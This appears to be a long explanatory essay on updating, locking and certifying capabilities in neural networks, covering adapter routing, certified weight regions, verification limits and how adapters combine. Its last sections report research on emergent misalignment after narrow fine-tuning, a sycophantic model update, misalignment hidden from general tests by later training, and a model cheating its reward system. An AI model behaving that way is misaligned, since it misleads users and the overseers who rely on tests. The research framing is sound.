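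Space also runs out quickly. With 16 bases per layer and eight in use at a time, two tasks can have separate bases only if every input of a task uses the same eight. A third task then has to share bases with the first two. Chaudhry suggests adding bases when the bank fills up, and says the lock would still protect the committed regions. But each commit recorded 16 selection weights per layer, so it contains no target for a seventeenth base. If the field ranks the new base among the top eight for an old input, the new base displaces one that the old task relied on.

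Even a base that is unused but not frozen may change during training. Chaudhry's optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, also applies weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. Unless the code exempts unused bases, they shrink too. At the paper's settings, the shrinkage is at most two millionths per step, which is far too small to explain any forgetting.

Tasks can still interfere with one another when the base model is frozen. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares a shared LoRA adapter with a shared lookup table from which the model retrieves information about short token sequences. After seven tasks, training only the table had changed the model's internal response to general mathematics text by 26%, compared with 97% for the adapter. But the tasks interfered with one another inside the table, and the model lost as much performance on old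 tasks as it did with the adapter. Forgetting depended much more on changes in the model's responses to the old tasks' own inputs than on changes in its responses to general text. To test a lock like Chaudhry's, a developer should therefore run the committed task's real inputs through the whole system and compare the outputs before and after further training, rather than rely on the lock loss at the anchors.

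### When an old input gets a new coordinate

The lock loss fixes what the field returns at certain coordinates, but a separate network assigns each input its coordinate. That network keeps learning during task B, because the separation loss works by changing the coordinates it assigns. The lock loss does not stop that network from moving task A's inputs as well. A request for a summary might land in the middle of A's region in March and outside it in June. The field would still pass its test at all 256 anchors, but it would use a different mix of bases for that request.

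Some of task A's inputs are unprotected from the start. The boundary leaves out 5% of the coordinates used to draw it, which would be about 200 of the 4,000 training examples. These are the least typical examples, and they have no anchors near them. If task A were medical advice, they might include the unusual cases that a developer most wants to protect.

The 256 anchors are sparse inside the region, since halving a 64-dimensional space along each axis produces about 18 billion billion compartments. A field can match the record at two anchors and differ between them. For example, 0.6 + z(1 − z) equals 0.6 at z = 0 and z = 1 but reaches 0.85 halfway between, which produces the last row of the earlier table. A small network like Chaudhry's may vary smoothly enough to stay close to its old values, but the lock loss doesn't guarantee it. The anchors also come from the fitted distribution, not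 from real inputs. Chaudhry acknowledges that the fit could be poor if a task's coordinates form several clusters. Many anchors might then fall in the empty space between clusters.

Similar systems have suffered from changes to both the router and the adapters. *MoB* (2025) argues that a router that chooses among parts of a network is learned, so it forgets like any other learned component. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately in a model that answers questions about images, using a pool of adapters and a learned router. They trained it on eight tasks in turn. After each task, they ran the first task's test questions through the current router and found that the way it distributed them among the adapters moved further from the original. They then froze the adapters and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy still fell short of its original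 level because later training had changed the adapters themselves, and the shortfall grew as the model learned more tasks.

Xie and colleagues reduced both problems. Final accuracy averaged 50.6% with no protection, 61.3% when they limited how much the router could change, and 65.9% when they also limited how much the adapters could change. Temporarily freezing adapters that earlier tasks needed but the current task hardly used raised it to 66.8%. These limits are soft, like EWC's, so the model still forgets some of what it learned.

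Some of the apparent forgetting in the unprotected model was a change of format. The first task expected answers such as "A", but the second used mostly lower-case answers, and the model began to write "a". After the second task, this change alone caused 70.6% of the answers that were correct in substance to be marked wrong. The third task used capital letters, and the score on the first task partly recovered, though the model may not have relearned anything. A person reading the answers would hardly notice such a change, but it could break software that expects a capital letter. A developer who tested only after the third task could have missed how bad the problem was one update earlier.

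### Rollback without restoration

Chaudhry's rollback only lifts the lock. If a developer unlocks the programming capability because the model writes unsafe code, the model will keep writing the same unsafe code until later training overwrites the capability, and the developer can't predict when that will happen or what will replace it.

Restoring an earlier version of the capability would require the old bases, the old field and the old coordinate network, but the commit record contains only the field's outputs at 256 points. A developer could save the missing parts in about 1.3 gigabytes per version. But restoring a shared bank would also undo what the model had since learned in it for other capabilities, a problem whole-model snapshots also have.

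The experiment trained on A, committed A, trained on B and then measured both. It did not test rollback or the use of two committed capabilities together. The paper also suggests that teams could develop capabilities in parallel, as long as their regions of coordinate space don't overlap. But each team would finish with its own altered version of the same 16 bases, and keeping the regions apart does not determine which version the combined model should use.

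### What would make the lock hold

A developer could close these gaps by freezing or copying everything that an old input passes through.

| Gap | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Later training changes a base | Freeze every base that the committed task uses | Less room for new tasks, or a larger bank |
| An old input gets a new coordinate | Keep a frozen copy of the coordinate network from the time of the commit | A new task can't claim inputs that the old network places in the committed region |
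| The field changes between anchors | Keep a frozen copy of the field as well | Under 1 megabyte for both copies |
| 5% of the old task's examples lie outside the region | Draw a wider boundary | The committed task claims more inputs that later tasks may need |

With these repairs, the system would first run each input through the saved coordinate network. If the resulting coordinate fell inside the committed region, the system would use the saved field and the frozen bases. None of these parts would have changed since the commit, so the same input would give the same output on the same software and hardware, whatever the model had learned since. The guarantee would cover the whole region instead of 256 points in it, and the anchors would no longer be necessary.

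The copies are small because the field and the coordinate network together have only about 200,000 weights. But freezing eight bases in every layer fixes about 160 million weights, or 0.65 gigabytes, which is some 24 times the size of an ordinary LoRA adapter in Chaudhry's experiment. The number of bases to freeze could be higher still, because different inputs of the same task may use different bases. If general instructions use all 16 between them, freezing those would leave none to train on code. New tasks could still share the frozen bases without changing them.

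The repair to the coordinate network creates conflicts between similar tasks. A request to explain a program in plain English might fall in the region for general instructions. If the developer has locked that region, training on code can't improve the answer, even though the request is partly about code.

A system with these repairs would look much like a set of separate frozen adapters with a fixed rule for choosing among them. *Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to this, which trains a very small adapter for each task and then freezes it. To decide how to combine the adapters, the system averages the lists of numbers that represent an input's tokens before they enter the model's layers. Those numbers come from a frozen part of the model, so later training doesn't change the average for a given input. The system compares this average with the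 averages recorded for each task and blends the adapters, weighting each one by how well its task fits.

When T5-Large was trained with Latent-LoRA on 15 varied language tasks, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.01 points. They fell by 27 points with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and by 48 with a single adapter trained on every task. On a second set of 15 tasks, the drop with Latent-LoRA was 0.6 to 0.7 points. Latent-LoRA added only 147,000 weights per task.

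The remaining losses can arise because a new task changes how the system divides an old input among the frozen adapters. Suppose an input's fit scores are 9 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. The system gives task 1's adapter a share of 9/10, or 0.9. If the developer adds a third task that fits the same input with a score of 5, that share falls to 9/15, or 0.6. The existing scores can also change, because the system recalculates a shared measure of spread after each task. To lock the behaviour exactly, the developer would have to keep the old division for every input that an earlier task covered.

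Other systems with frozen routing still overwrite capabilities. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) chooses among adapters by running text through the base model with every adapter switched off, so learning a new task doesn't affect how the base model represents an old one. But if new data resembles an old task, the system trains that task's adapter further, and if the data is unfamiliar and the adapter pool is full, it overwrites the adapter it has used least. Celik and colleagues say that grouping similar tasks prevents such losses in practice. However, a lock should also protect capabilities that a model may seldom need, such as recognising a medical emergency.

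A fixed rule for choosing adapters also makes mistakes, which can reduce performance more than forgetting does. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) measures this loss on three image-recognition tests by comparing a system that is given each image's task with one that must infer it.

| Test | Accuracy when the task is known | Accuracy when the system infers it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9% | 88.6% |
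| ImageNet-R | 86.2% | 73.3% |
| CUB-200 | 89.8% | 87.0% |

Von Oswald and colleagues had found a larger gap on handwritten digits. Their hypernetwork scored 99.8% when they specified the task, but 69.5% when it had to infer the task from how uncertain its answers were. A developer can therefore lock every adapter and still have a model that often uses the wrong one. The lock also preserves these mistakes, because correcting them would mean changing the rule for choosing adapters, and so changing the behaviour the developer had committed.

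Researchers disagree about whether to freeze a learned router. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (2024) finds that, in a simplified model, the system converges only if training stops updating the router after enough rounds. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) argues for a mild penalty during transitions between tasks instead, because freezing the router severely limits what a large model can learn next. The penalty may well produce a better model on average, but a developer who uses it can't promise that an old input will still reach the same adapters.

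A perfect lock would also prevent improvements. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, the model's score on questions about art rose by 10.4 points while it trained on later tasks, and a lock on that capability would have prevented this gain. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their penalty lets old tasks benefit only weakly from new learning. A lock also preserves any faults present at the commit. To correct one, the developer has to unlock the capability or train and commit a replacement.

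## Proving that an update preserves a property

Often a developer needs only a minimum standard rather than an exact lock, such as a medical classifier staying at least 90% accurate whatever it learns next. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove before an update that the model will still meet such a standard. The method looks for a region of weight values in which every model meets the standard. The developer can then train on any data, as long as the finished weights lie inside the region. This limit is strict, unlike Chaudhry's lock loss, which can rise during training in exchange for gains on a new task.

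The developer first picks a score φ for which lower is better, such as the error rate, and the worst acceptable value δ. A region T of weight values is a locally invariant domain if it is connected, contains the model's current weights, and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

E is the average over all inputs x and correct answers y that the task might produce. If φ is the error rate and δ is 0.1, every model in T answers at least 90% of questions correctly on average. The new training data don't appear in the definition, so the guarantee holds even if somebody chose those data to do damage. If the current model meets the standard, a region containing only its current weights also qualifies, but the model can't learn anything without leaving that region, so the aim is to find a large one.

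### One weight, three requirements

Take a model with a single weight w, whose output for an input x is wx. It must give at least 1 for an input of 2 and at most 8 for an input of 10, so w must be in the range from 0.5 to 0.8, inclusive. Suppose w is 0.6 and training on a new task moves it to 1.1. The developer projects the update, which means replacing 1.1 with the nearest value in the allowed range, 0.8. Both requirements still hold, but for an input of 1 the model now gives 0.8 instead of the 1.1 that the new task called for.

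A further requirement can use up the remaining room.

| Requirements | Allowed values of w | Result of an update to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| w ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 and above | 1.1 |
| w ≥ 0.5 and w ≤ 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same, and an input of 5 must give at least 4 (w ≥ 0.8) | Only 0.8 | 0.8, and w can never move again |
| The same, but an input of 5 must give at least 4.5 (w ≥ 0.9) | None | The developer has to drop a requirement or use a larger model |

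With several tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region for each and keep the overlap, which can only shrink as tasks accumulate.

### Bounding every model in the region

A region contains infinitely many models, so nobody can test them one at a time. The researchers therefore use box-shaped regions, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit, and calculate the resulting limits on each layer's output in turn. Suppose the input is 3, the first layer multiplies it by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight between 1.8 and 2.2. The first layer's output lies between 2.7 and 3.3, so the final output lies between 4.86 and 7.26 for every model in the box.

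A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. To check an example, the researchers compare the lowest score that any model in the box could give the correct class with the highest scores that any could give the others. If the correct class gets at least 2.0 and no other class can get more than 1.7, every model in the box gets that example right. The share of examples that pass is the certified accuracy. Computing it takes at most about four times as long as running the model normally.

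This interval arithmetic can overstate a range but never understate it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two numbers, a and b, that each lie between −1 and 1. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts (a + b) + (a − b) between −4 and 4. But that expression equals 2a, which stays between −2 and 2. These overestimates can't produce a false certificate, but they make the method reject boxes that meet the standard.

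The search for a large box maximises

size(T) + λ(δ − φ_worst)

where φ_worst is the interval bound on the average score. Whenever φ_worst exceeds δ, the search raises λ, so that violations cost more. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the search no slope to follow, so it uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer instead. Afterwards the researchers compute the certified accuracy of the finished box, in case the search ended outside the limit.

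The largest box isn't always the most useful, because the search can enlarge a box by giving wide limits to weights that hardly affect the output while leaving the important ones almost fixed. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task had appeared early. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search and projects each update into the nearest one, or into the one that gives the lowest error on the new task.

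### From a sample to the whole task

The definition covers every input the task might produce, but a developer has only a finite sample, and a model may do well on it by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin to subtract from the measured accuracy to get a lower bound on the true accuracy. If the accuracy is measured on N random examples and the bound may be wrong with probability at most β, the margin is √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

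| Examples | Margin at 95% confidence | Guaranteed accuracy if the sample gives 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7 points | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 86.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 88.8% |

The margin is valid only if the examples were not used to choose the box, because otherwise the search could fit the box to them. The paper's text requires held-out examples, but its pseudocode uses the same data to train the model and compute the box.

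### How much a certified model can still learn

The idea of a safe box of weights goes back to InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. InterContiNet trains a model on a task, puts a wide box around its weights, and shrinks the box until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one. In a test on small pictures of clothing, the model was 95.3% accurate after the first task. With the fraction set at 95%, its accuracy on that task's training examples could never fall below about 90.5%.

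The table shows average accuracy after five tasks of two classes each. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. The Learning without Forgetting method trains the updated model to keep reproducing the old model's outputs.

| Test | InterContiNet | EWC | Learning without Forgetting | All tasks trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model told which two digits to choose between | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
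| MNIST, choice among all ten digits | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, model told which two classes to choose between | 72.6% | 67.3% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, choice among all ten classes | 19.1% | 11.8% | 13.9% | 82.7% |

On CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues also had to set the guaranteed fraction at only 10%. A model with 90% accuracy would then be guaranteed only 9% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Actual accuracy can stay well above the guaranteed minimum, however. On the clothing pictures, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% even with the fraction set at 5%.

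Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found their own method more stable than InterContiNet, which tended to shrink its boxes until they were almost closed. Their method was also faster, learning two MNIST tasks in 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training. They certified a whole network on MNIST, but it had only two convolutional layers and a final layer, with at most tens of thousands of weights in total. Average accuracy was competitive with the uncertified methods, but every method's accuracy fell as tasks accumulated when the model had to choose among all ten digits.

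A separate two-task test shows how much the box can restrict learning. The model reached only 20% accuracy on the new digits in an ordinary box. Accuracy rose to about 39% when the researchers froze the 5% of weights that mattered most to the old task and searched for a box over the rest, and to 73% when they used a sample of the new task's data to decide which weights to leave free. The guarantee for the old task holds whatever the model learns next, but the model learns much better if the developer knows the new task in advance.

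Storing examples of old tasks also helps when the model can't learn a new task inside its box. The developer can compute a new box around the current weights and check it against the stored examples. With 15,000 stored examples, this method beat a standard replay method on the ten-digit test. But each new box used only 200 examples per old task, which gives a margin of almost 9 points.

In the other experiments, the researchers certified only the last part of a larger model. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, on the first task and then updated only its final classifier. When each task was to decide whether a picture showed an animal, their method was more accurate than the uncertified methods, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than their measured accuracy.

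For hate speech, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used five existing language models to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a single layer to classify the lists. They certified this layer's accuracy on one dataset, Jigsaw, and then updated it on five others. The updates sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new dataset. In some cases the certified classifier matched or beat a baseline trained with EWC, but the baseline always used the same language model, M2-BERT, so better language models may explain part of the advantage. The results were similar for a classifier that labeled reviews as positive or negative and was trained first in English, then updated on other languages. The researchers plot the guaranteed accuracies without listing them, and describe them as conservative but high enough to be useful.

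### SafeAdapt and individual decisions

A model that performs well on average can still make a few disastrous errors. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses certified regions to protect every dangerous decision separately in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one test, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. It then learns a new map with the holes in different places, and must remain safe on the old one.

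The researchers list every square of the old map from which some move could lead into a hole. On each of these squares, the agent's preferred move must be safe. To check this for a whole box of weights, they bound the total probability the agent gives to safe moves. Suppose a square has two safe moves. If they share more than 2/3 of the probability, one of them has more than 1/3 and the unsafe moves together have less than 1/3, so the preferred move is safe. With M safe moves, the threshold is M/(M + 1). Because the list is complete, the proof does not have to allow for sampling error.

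| Method | 4×4 map: dangerous squares still handled safely | 4×4 map: success on the new map | 8×8 map: dangerous squares still handled safely | 8×8 map: success on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

SafeAdapt did not reduce the agent's success on the small map, but reduced it somewhat on the large one. The agent's network was tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

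The proof covers safety but not whether the agent reaches its goal. On a 6×6 map, the agent stayed safe on every dangerous square but reached the old goal in only 80% of runs. An agent that walked in circles forever would satisfy the safety requirement too. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred move. If it chose moves at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually choose words, it could step into a hole.

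### What the guarantee covers

For a classifier, the guarantee covers one score, averaged over one kind of input, and holds for every update that ends inside the region. The developer can check an update by comparing each weight with its lower and upper limits, without running the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues see a use for this in medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration allows pre-planned updates if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe. They also suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune its model within a certified region.

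The company would then need to know that a customer's weights are inside the region. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that could help by showing that an update respects a declared limit without revealing the weights. For GPT-2, a 1.7-megabyte proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The limits apply to the overall size of the change, its rank, or the number of weights changed, so the method would need to be extended to check a separate interval for each weight. It also constrains only the weights, so a certified region would still be needed to link them to behaviour.

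Behaviour that the score doesn't measure can change freely. If a developer certifies only accuracy on medical questions, an update inside the region could still make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Protecting refusals requires a separate score and region, which leaves less room for learning. The certificate also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If the sample consists of questions from doctors, accuracy on questions from patients could fall below the minimum.

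The guaranteed minimum applies to an average score, so a model that stays above it could still start getting every question about a rare emergency wrong. A developer could partly prevent this by requiring all the stored emergency questions to pass the interval check, much as SafeAdapt does with dangerous squares. Any stored example that passes keeps its correct answer throughout the region, but a new question about the same emergency wouldn't be protected.

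### The distance to a whole language model

In the hate-speech and review experiments, the language model stayed frozen, and the certified layer had only a few thousand weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method applies in principle to a model of any size. In practice, the bounds loosen as a network gets deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen.

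Even when bounds are tight, the effects of weight changes can compound across layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers, as Mistral-7B does, and each layer multiplies its input by a single weight that can change by up to 10% in either direction. The final output could then be anywhere from 0.03 to 21 times its original value. Keeping the output within 10% of that value would mean limiting each weight's change to about 0.3%.

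Interval arithmetic also adds its own error. In experiments with ranges of inputs instead of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with interval arithmetic in some intermediate steps. This made practically no difference in a network with two layers of 256 units, but shifted the bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. Tighter methods need much more memory. Exact methods always give a definite answer given enough time, but in the worst case that time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

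The most advanced verification tools mostly solve a different problem, in which the weights are fixed and only the input varies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 such tools. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The transformer benchmark used image models with 68,000 to 76,000 weights, which its designers had made shallower and narrower than usual. Mistral-7B has about 95,000 times as many weights as the larger of these. The text benchmark, like the hate-speech experiment, used only a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights. The tools are becoming quicker to build (the one in second place took two months to build with Claude Code), but this doesn't remove the exponential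 worst case.

It is also hard to cover every input when the inputs are text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion billion four-token texts, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one. Certified regions avoid this by guaranteeing an average over a sample, but they need a score that interval arithmetic can bound, which is feasible for a multiple-choice answer. In a written answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so if the bounds allow two different first tokens, the verifier has to follow both continuations, and the branches multiply from there. There is also no formula for whether a page of medical advice is sound. For a whole language model, developers therefore still depend on statistical tests after each update.

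## Extending and combining capabilities, and whether they behave as separate units

Testing a model after each update would take much less work if its capabilities were separate units. A developer who taught a model tax law could then test only tax law and rely on earlier results for everything else. Programmers routinely depend on this kind of separation, and proposals to version single capabilities assume that models have something like it.

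### What a software module has

A function that calculates sales tax, for example, has an interface that defines what it accepts (a price and a country) and what it returns (an amount). Its code lists its dependencies, such as a table of tax rates. The function is isolated if the programming language stops it from changing data elsewhere in the program. A test can check the function against its specification, such as that a 20% tax on a price of 100 must come to 20. A programmer can replace it with a faster function that meets the same specification, and the rest of the program will keep working.

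| Property | Sales-tax function | Capability in an ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|
| Declared interface | Accepts a price and a country, returns an amount | Any text might draw on it, and no record says which texts do |
| Known dependencies | The code names them | It uses weights that also serve other capabilities, and nobody has a list |
| Isolation | The language or operating system enforces it | None, unless the developer builds it in |
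| Testable specification | One fixed right answer per input | A success rate on the inputs that somebody chose to test |

Combining modules has further requirements, which Scholak (2025) sets out in an essay on Anthropic's Skills, folders of instructions and scripts that Claude loads when a task seems to need them. Each part's output has to fit the next part's input. Grouping must not matter, so that joining A to B and then adding C gives the same result as joining A to a finished combination of B and C. Anyone who understands the parts can then work out what the whole will do. Skills don't meet these conditions, because Claude chooses which folders to use and in what order, and the result may depend on the grouping.

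Adding the weights of several adapters satisfies the grouping rule, since a sum is the same in any order, apart from rounding. But knowing what each adapter does alone is not enough to predict what the sum will do.

### Several modules at once

Roland and colleagues tested combinations of modules in GRAM, which gives each special subject its own module during pretraining. They measured how well a model predicted virology papers with only the virology module on, then with the cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code modules on as well. The model predicted the papers equally well in both cases. They repeated the test with four LoRA adapters, each trained separately on the same frozen base. With all four adapters on, the model got worse at general text and at every special subject.

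With four adapters, a layer's output is

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + B₃A₃x + B₄A₄x

Each adapter was trained without the other three. Nothing in the Lisp adapter's training pushed its contribution towards zero on virology papers, so it can add an error there. Errors can also grow from layer to layer, because the x that reaches a later layer already includes what all four adapters added in earlier layers. Weight differences from ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same errors when combined, since each product BA is also a weight difference.

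The loss on general text is more surprising, because every adapter had trained on general text alongside its own subject. Perhaps several adapters learned the same correction. If the base model's output is too low by 1 and four adapters each add 1, the combined output is too high by 3.

GRAM also adds up its modules' contributions, but it trains the core to work with them by switching on a random module for a fraction of the general text. Roland and colleagues varied that fraction on the children's stories, using their scale on which 1 matches an ordinary model trained on everything. When no general batches had a module on, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with the modules off and 0.87 with one on. When 40% to 80% of general batches had one on, both scores were about 0.93. When every batch did, the core came to depend on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79. Raising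 the fraction also lowered the score on the modules' own topics, from 1.05 to 0.92. The developer therefore has to train the model to tolerate different combinations, and loses some performance by doing so.

This doesn't fully explain GRAM's advantage, because the practice involved only one module at a time. Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for why GRAM combines better than LoRA, and don't know whether the advantage would persist in other settings. If it does, GRAM could save many training runs. Four modules give 16 possible configurations, and data filtering would need a separate training run for each.

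The experiment shows that modules can be on together without interfering with each other. But the researchers scored each subject's text separately, so they did not test whether a model can use two modules on one problem, such as writing Lisp code to analyse viral genomes.

### Skills learned as new words

In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether a model can apply two separately learned skills to the same problem. They froze the model's weights and added 20 tokens to its vocabulary for each skill. They then trained the numbers that represent those tokens until including the tokens in a prompt helped the model perform the skill.

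Some ordinary words already work a little like this. When the researchers asked open models to perform the logical operation XOR from three examples, adding the name "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy more than a written description did. The name of a related operation, "XNOR", which is much rarer in print, didn't help.

For the main test, they taught a model with 0.5 billion weights seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting and reversing, and then froze it. They then trained tokens for two more operations. One moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. The other turns even digits into 1 and odd digits into 0, so 472 becomes 101. The training examples combined the new operation with old ones but always left one old operation out. The table shows how accurately the model combined the new operation with the one left out.

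| Most operations in any training example | Even-or-odd skill with the unfamiliar operation | Shift skill with the unfamiliar operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 46% |
| 2 | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 85% | 72% |

A skill that the model had practised only on its own combined poorly with others, so here too the ability to combine skills came largely from training. LoRA adapters learned the combinations seen in training almost perfectly but did worse than the tokens on unfamiliar ones. Using more than 20 tokens per skill also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, probably because the extra parameters let the tokens overfit to the combinations in the training data.

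The two sets of tokens also worked together without joint training. For example, shifting 472 and then applying the even-or-odd rule gives 110. The tokens did better than prompts with up to 100 worked examples of each skill. In a test with ordinary language, the researchers trained tokens for two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, on Llama 3.2 3B. They then asked the model for 50 short texts that used both and had GPT-5 judge them. The model scored highly on both skills when the prompt contained both sets of tokens, but training on either skill alone did not teach it the other.

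Skill tokens are easy to lock and roll back. The model's weights never change, so adding or deleting a token can't affect any prompt that doesn't contain it. The tokens are less dependable when combined. Tokens that worked alone failed 15% to 28% of the time when paired with another, a rate programmers would not accept from functions in a program. The frozen model must already have most of what a new skill requires. Berthon and colleagues tested only skills with clear definitions, and call the work an initial proof of concept.

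### When each part passes and the whole fails

Suppose a model's output for an input x is 2x + uvx, where u and v are weights in successive layers and both are 0 in the base model. A tax adapter changes u to 5, and a medical adapter changes v to 4. The formula leaves out the other weights that each adapter uses for its own task. An input of 1 should still give 2.

| Adapters in use | u | v | Output for an input of 1 |
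|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tax | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Medical | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 22 |

With either adapter alone, this output is 2x for every input, so no test of one adapter could reveal the fault. The fault appears only when both are on, because the second layer multiplies what the first layer produces. OpenAI may have met a less clear-cut version of this problem in April 2025, when it combined changes to GPT-4o that had looked beneficial separately and the resulting model was sycophantic.

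Twenty adapters make 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets. A developer can't test every set, but can record which ones have passed and block the others. To lock combined capabilities, the developer would then commit the tested set, with a version number for each adapter in it.

Software has this problem too. Ten parts with ten possible states each have ten billion possible joint states. Scholak notes that proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. Programmers manage this complexity by restricting how parts can affect each other, but adapters that act on the same layers have no such restriction.

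### Narrow training with broad effects

Adding a single capability to a model can change others. For example, after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it has appeared across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even with LoRA adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible. Even a small, fully removable adapter can therefore change the model's behavior on many subjects while it is attached.

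A model trained on insecure code could learn to write bad code or to be harmful in general, and both fit the training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research in which models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets changed their internal activity in nearly the same direction. A later paper by the same group argues that training arrives at the broad solution because it is easier to learn than the narrow one.

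*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by removing a small set of directions from a model's internal activity throughout narrow fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the original directions to a model that had received no narrow fine-tuning made it misaligned too, so the model already had what it needed for the broad behaviour. The narrow update had changed something that other behaviours also depended on, and no list of dependencies recorded it.

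If these dependencies exist before an update, a developer might be able to find them in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Testers could use this to choose which questions unrelated to the fine-tuning to check first.

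Researchers still disagree about what explains emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes it as an erosion of earlier safety training. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. It also found that changes inside LoRA adapters, which earlier work had taken as a signature of the effect, did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour. The size of the effect is also uncertain because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out, scores for the same answers change substantially with a different judge or threshold. It is still unsafe to test an update only on its own subject, since the critics also observe the broad change.

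A little training on good examples may not realign a model as quickly after an update misaligns it as some studies had reported. Rao and colleagues found that most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the responses. *Knowingly Wrong* describes another experiment, in which further training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training data. Detaching the adapter or restoring a snapshot avoids this problem. A developer who can do neither and retrains the model instead should test it with prompts similar to the data that caused the misalignment.

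### Spare routes and shared knowledge

A model may also have more than one way to do the same thing. Suppose it gives the right answer whenever its evidence for that answer reaches 1, and two separate routes through the network each supply 1.2. Deleting either route alone leaves enough evidence for the right answer. An auditor who tested the routes by deleting one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, and a developer who deleted only one would fail to remove the capability.

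A lock that blocks one kind of weight change may fail because training can produce the same behavior through other changes. In the persona experiment, the researchers also tried keeping the same directions out of the weight updates instead of the internal activity. The misalignment appeared just as before, presumably because other weight changes could produce the same activity.

Other parts of a network support several capabilities, and separating those parts lowers performance. On the children's stories, Roland and colleagues compared a GRAM core that never learned from the special topics with one that always did.

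| Core learns from special topics | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

An older design, DEMix, gives each subject its own block and has no large shared block. In the same test, it scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues think this is because each block had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data.

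A useful virology module must therefore rely on English, chemistry and general biology that it doesn't contain. Roland and colleagues say that no method may be able to cleanly separate harmful and useful capabilities that share this much knowledge, as with biological weapons and vaccines.

### Imposing boundaries

Advocates of selective modularity accept that most of a network will remain entangled. They want to separate only the few capabilities or tendencies that matter most for safety, using methods such as gradient routing. For example, a developer might let a model learn to cheat its reward system in one part of the network and then delete that part, hoping that any general tendency to cheat would also be removed. Confining a tendency to one place would also give researchers a smaller part of the network to study.

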